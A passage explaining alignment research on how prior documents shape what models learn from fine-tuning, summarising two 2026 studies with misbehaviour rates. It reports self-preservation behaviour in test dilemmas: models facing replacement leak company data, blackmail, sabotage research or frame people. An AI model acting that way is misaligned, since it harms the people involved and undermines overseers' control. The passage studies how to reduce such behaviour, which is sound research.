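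Developers of language models also rely on generalisation from demonstrations, but on a much larger scale. They fine-tune a model on examples of good responses, which is a form of behaviour cloning, and hope that it will behave well in situations unlike the examples. The model has no separate reward that anyone could extract and reuse. How it generalises depends on the examples and on everything it learned before fine-tuning.

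Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolate the second influence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explain these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explain them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

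The same demonstrations led to two different values, depending on the earlier documents. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the demonstrations did contribute. But they could not determine the value alone, just as four-block demonstrations could not determine the goal of unstacking.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. In one set of tests, a model acts as a company's email agent and finds information that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Li and colleagues trained two models on documents about how to think about self-preservation and then on ordinary conversations. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only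 to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, this alternative did as well on the second model, where both approaches brought the rate close to zero.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which training examples generalise, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

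| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

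Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation had only a small effect. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. Examples in which the model only gives advice and takes no action worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests.

The difference was greater outside these tests, on separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later Claude models did. A good score on tests that resemble the training data can therefore hide a failure to generalise.

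As a last step, Claude rewrote each response in the advice examples to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training on advice examples, so the subject of the examples was probably not what made them work.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution itself. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% when they used a large set that emphasised stories about well-behaved AIs. They warn that a model trained this way may recite the constitution perfectly and still not act on it.

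The documents in both experiments are a prior that people wrote deliberately and can read and revise, but most of a language model's prior comes from pretraining, where nobody chose it. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the test scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and continued them, and that it had probably learned from science fiction how an AI in such a story behaves. When they gave the AI in a scenario a name other than Claude, misbehaviour rose considerably. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. A designer can see that buttons are missing by reading MEIP's list of ten functions and relations, whereas the influence of old science fiction was discovered only after a test had provoked it.
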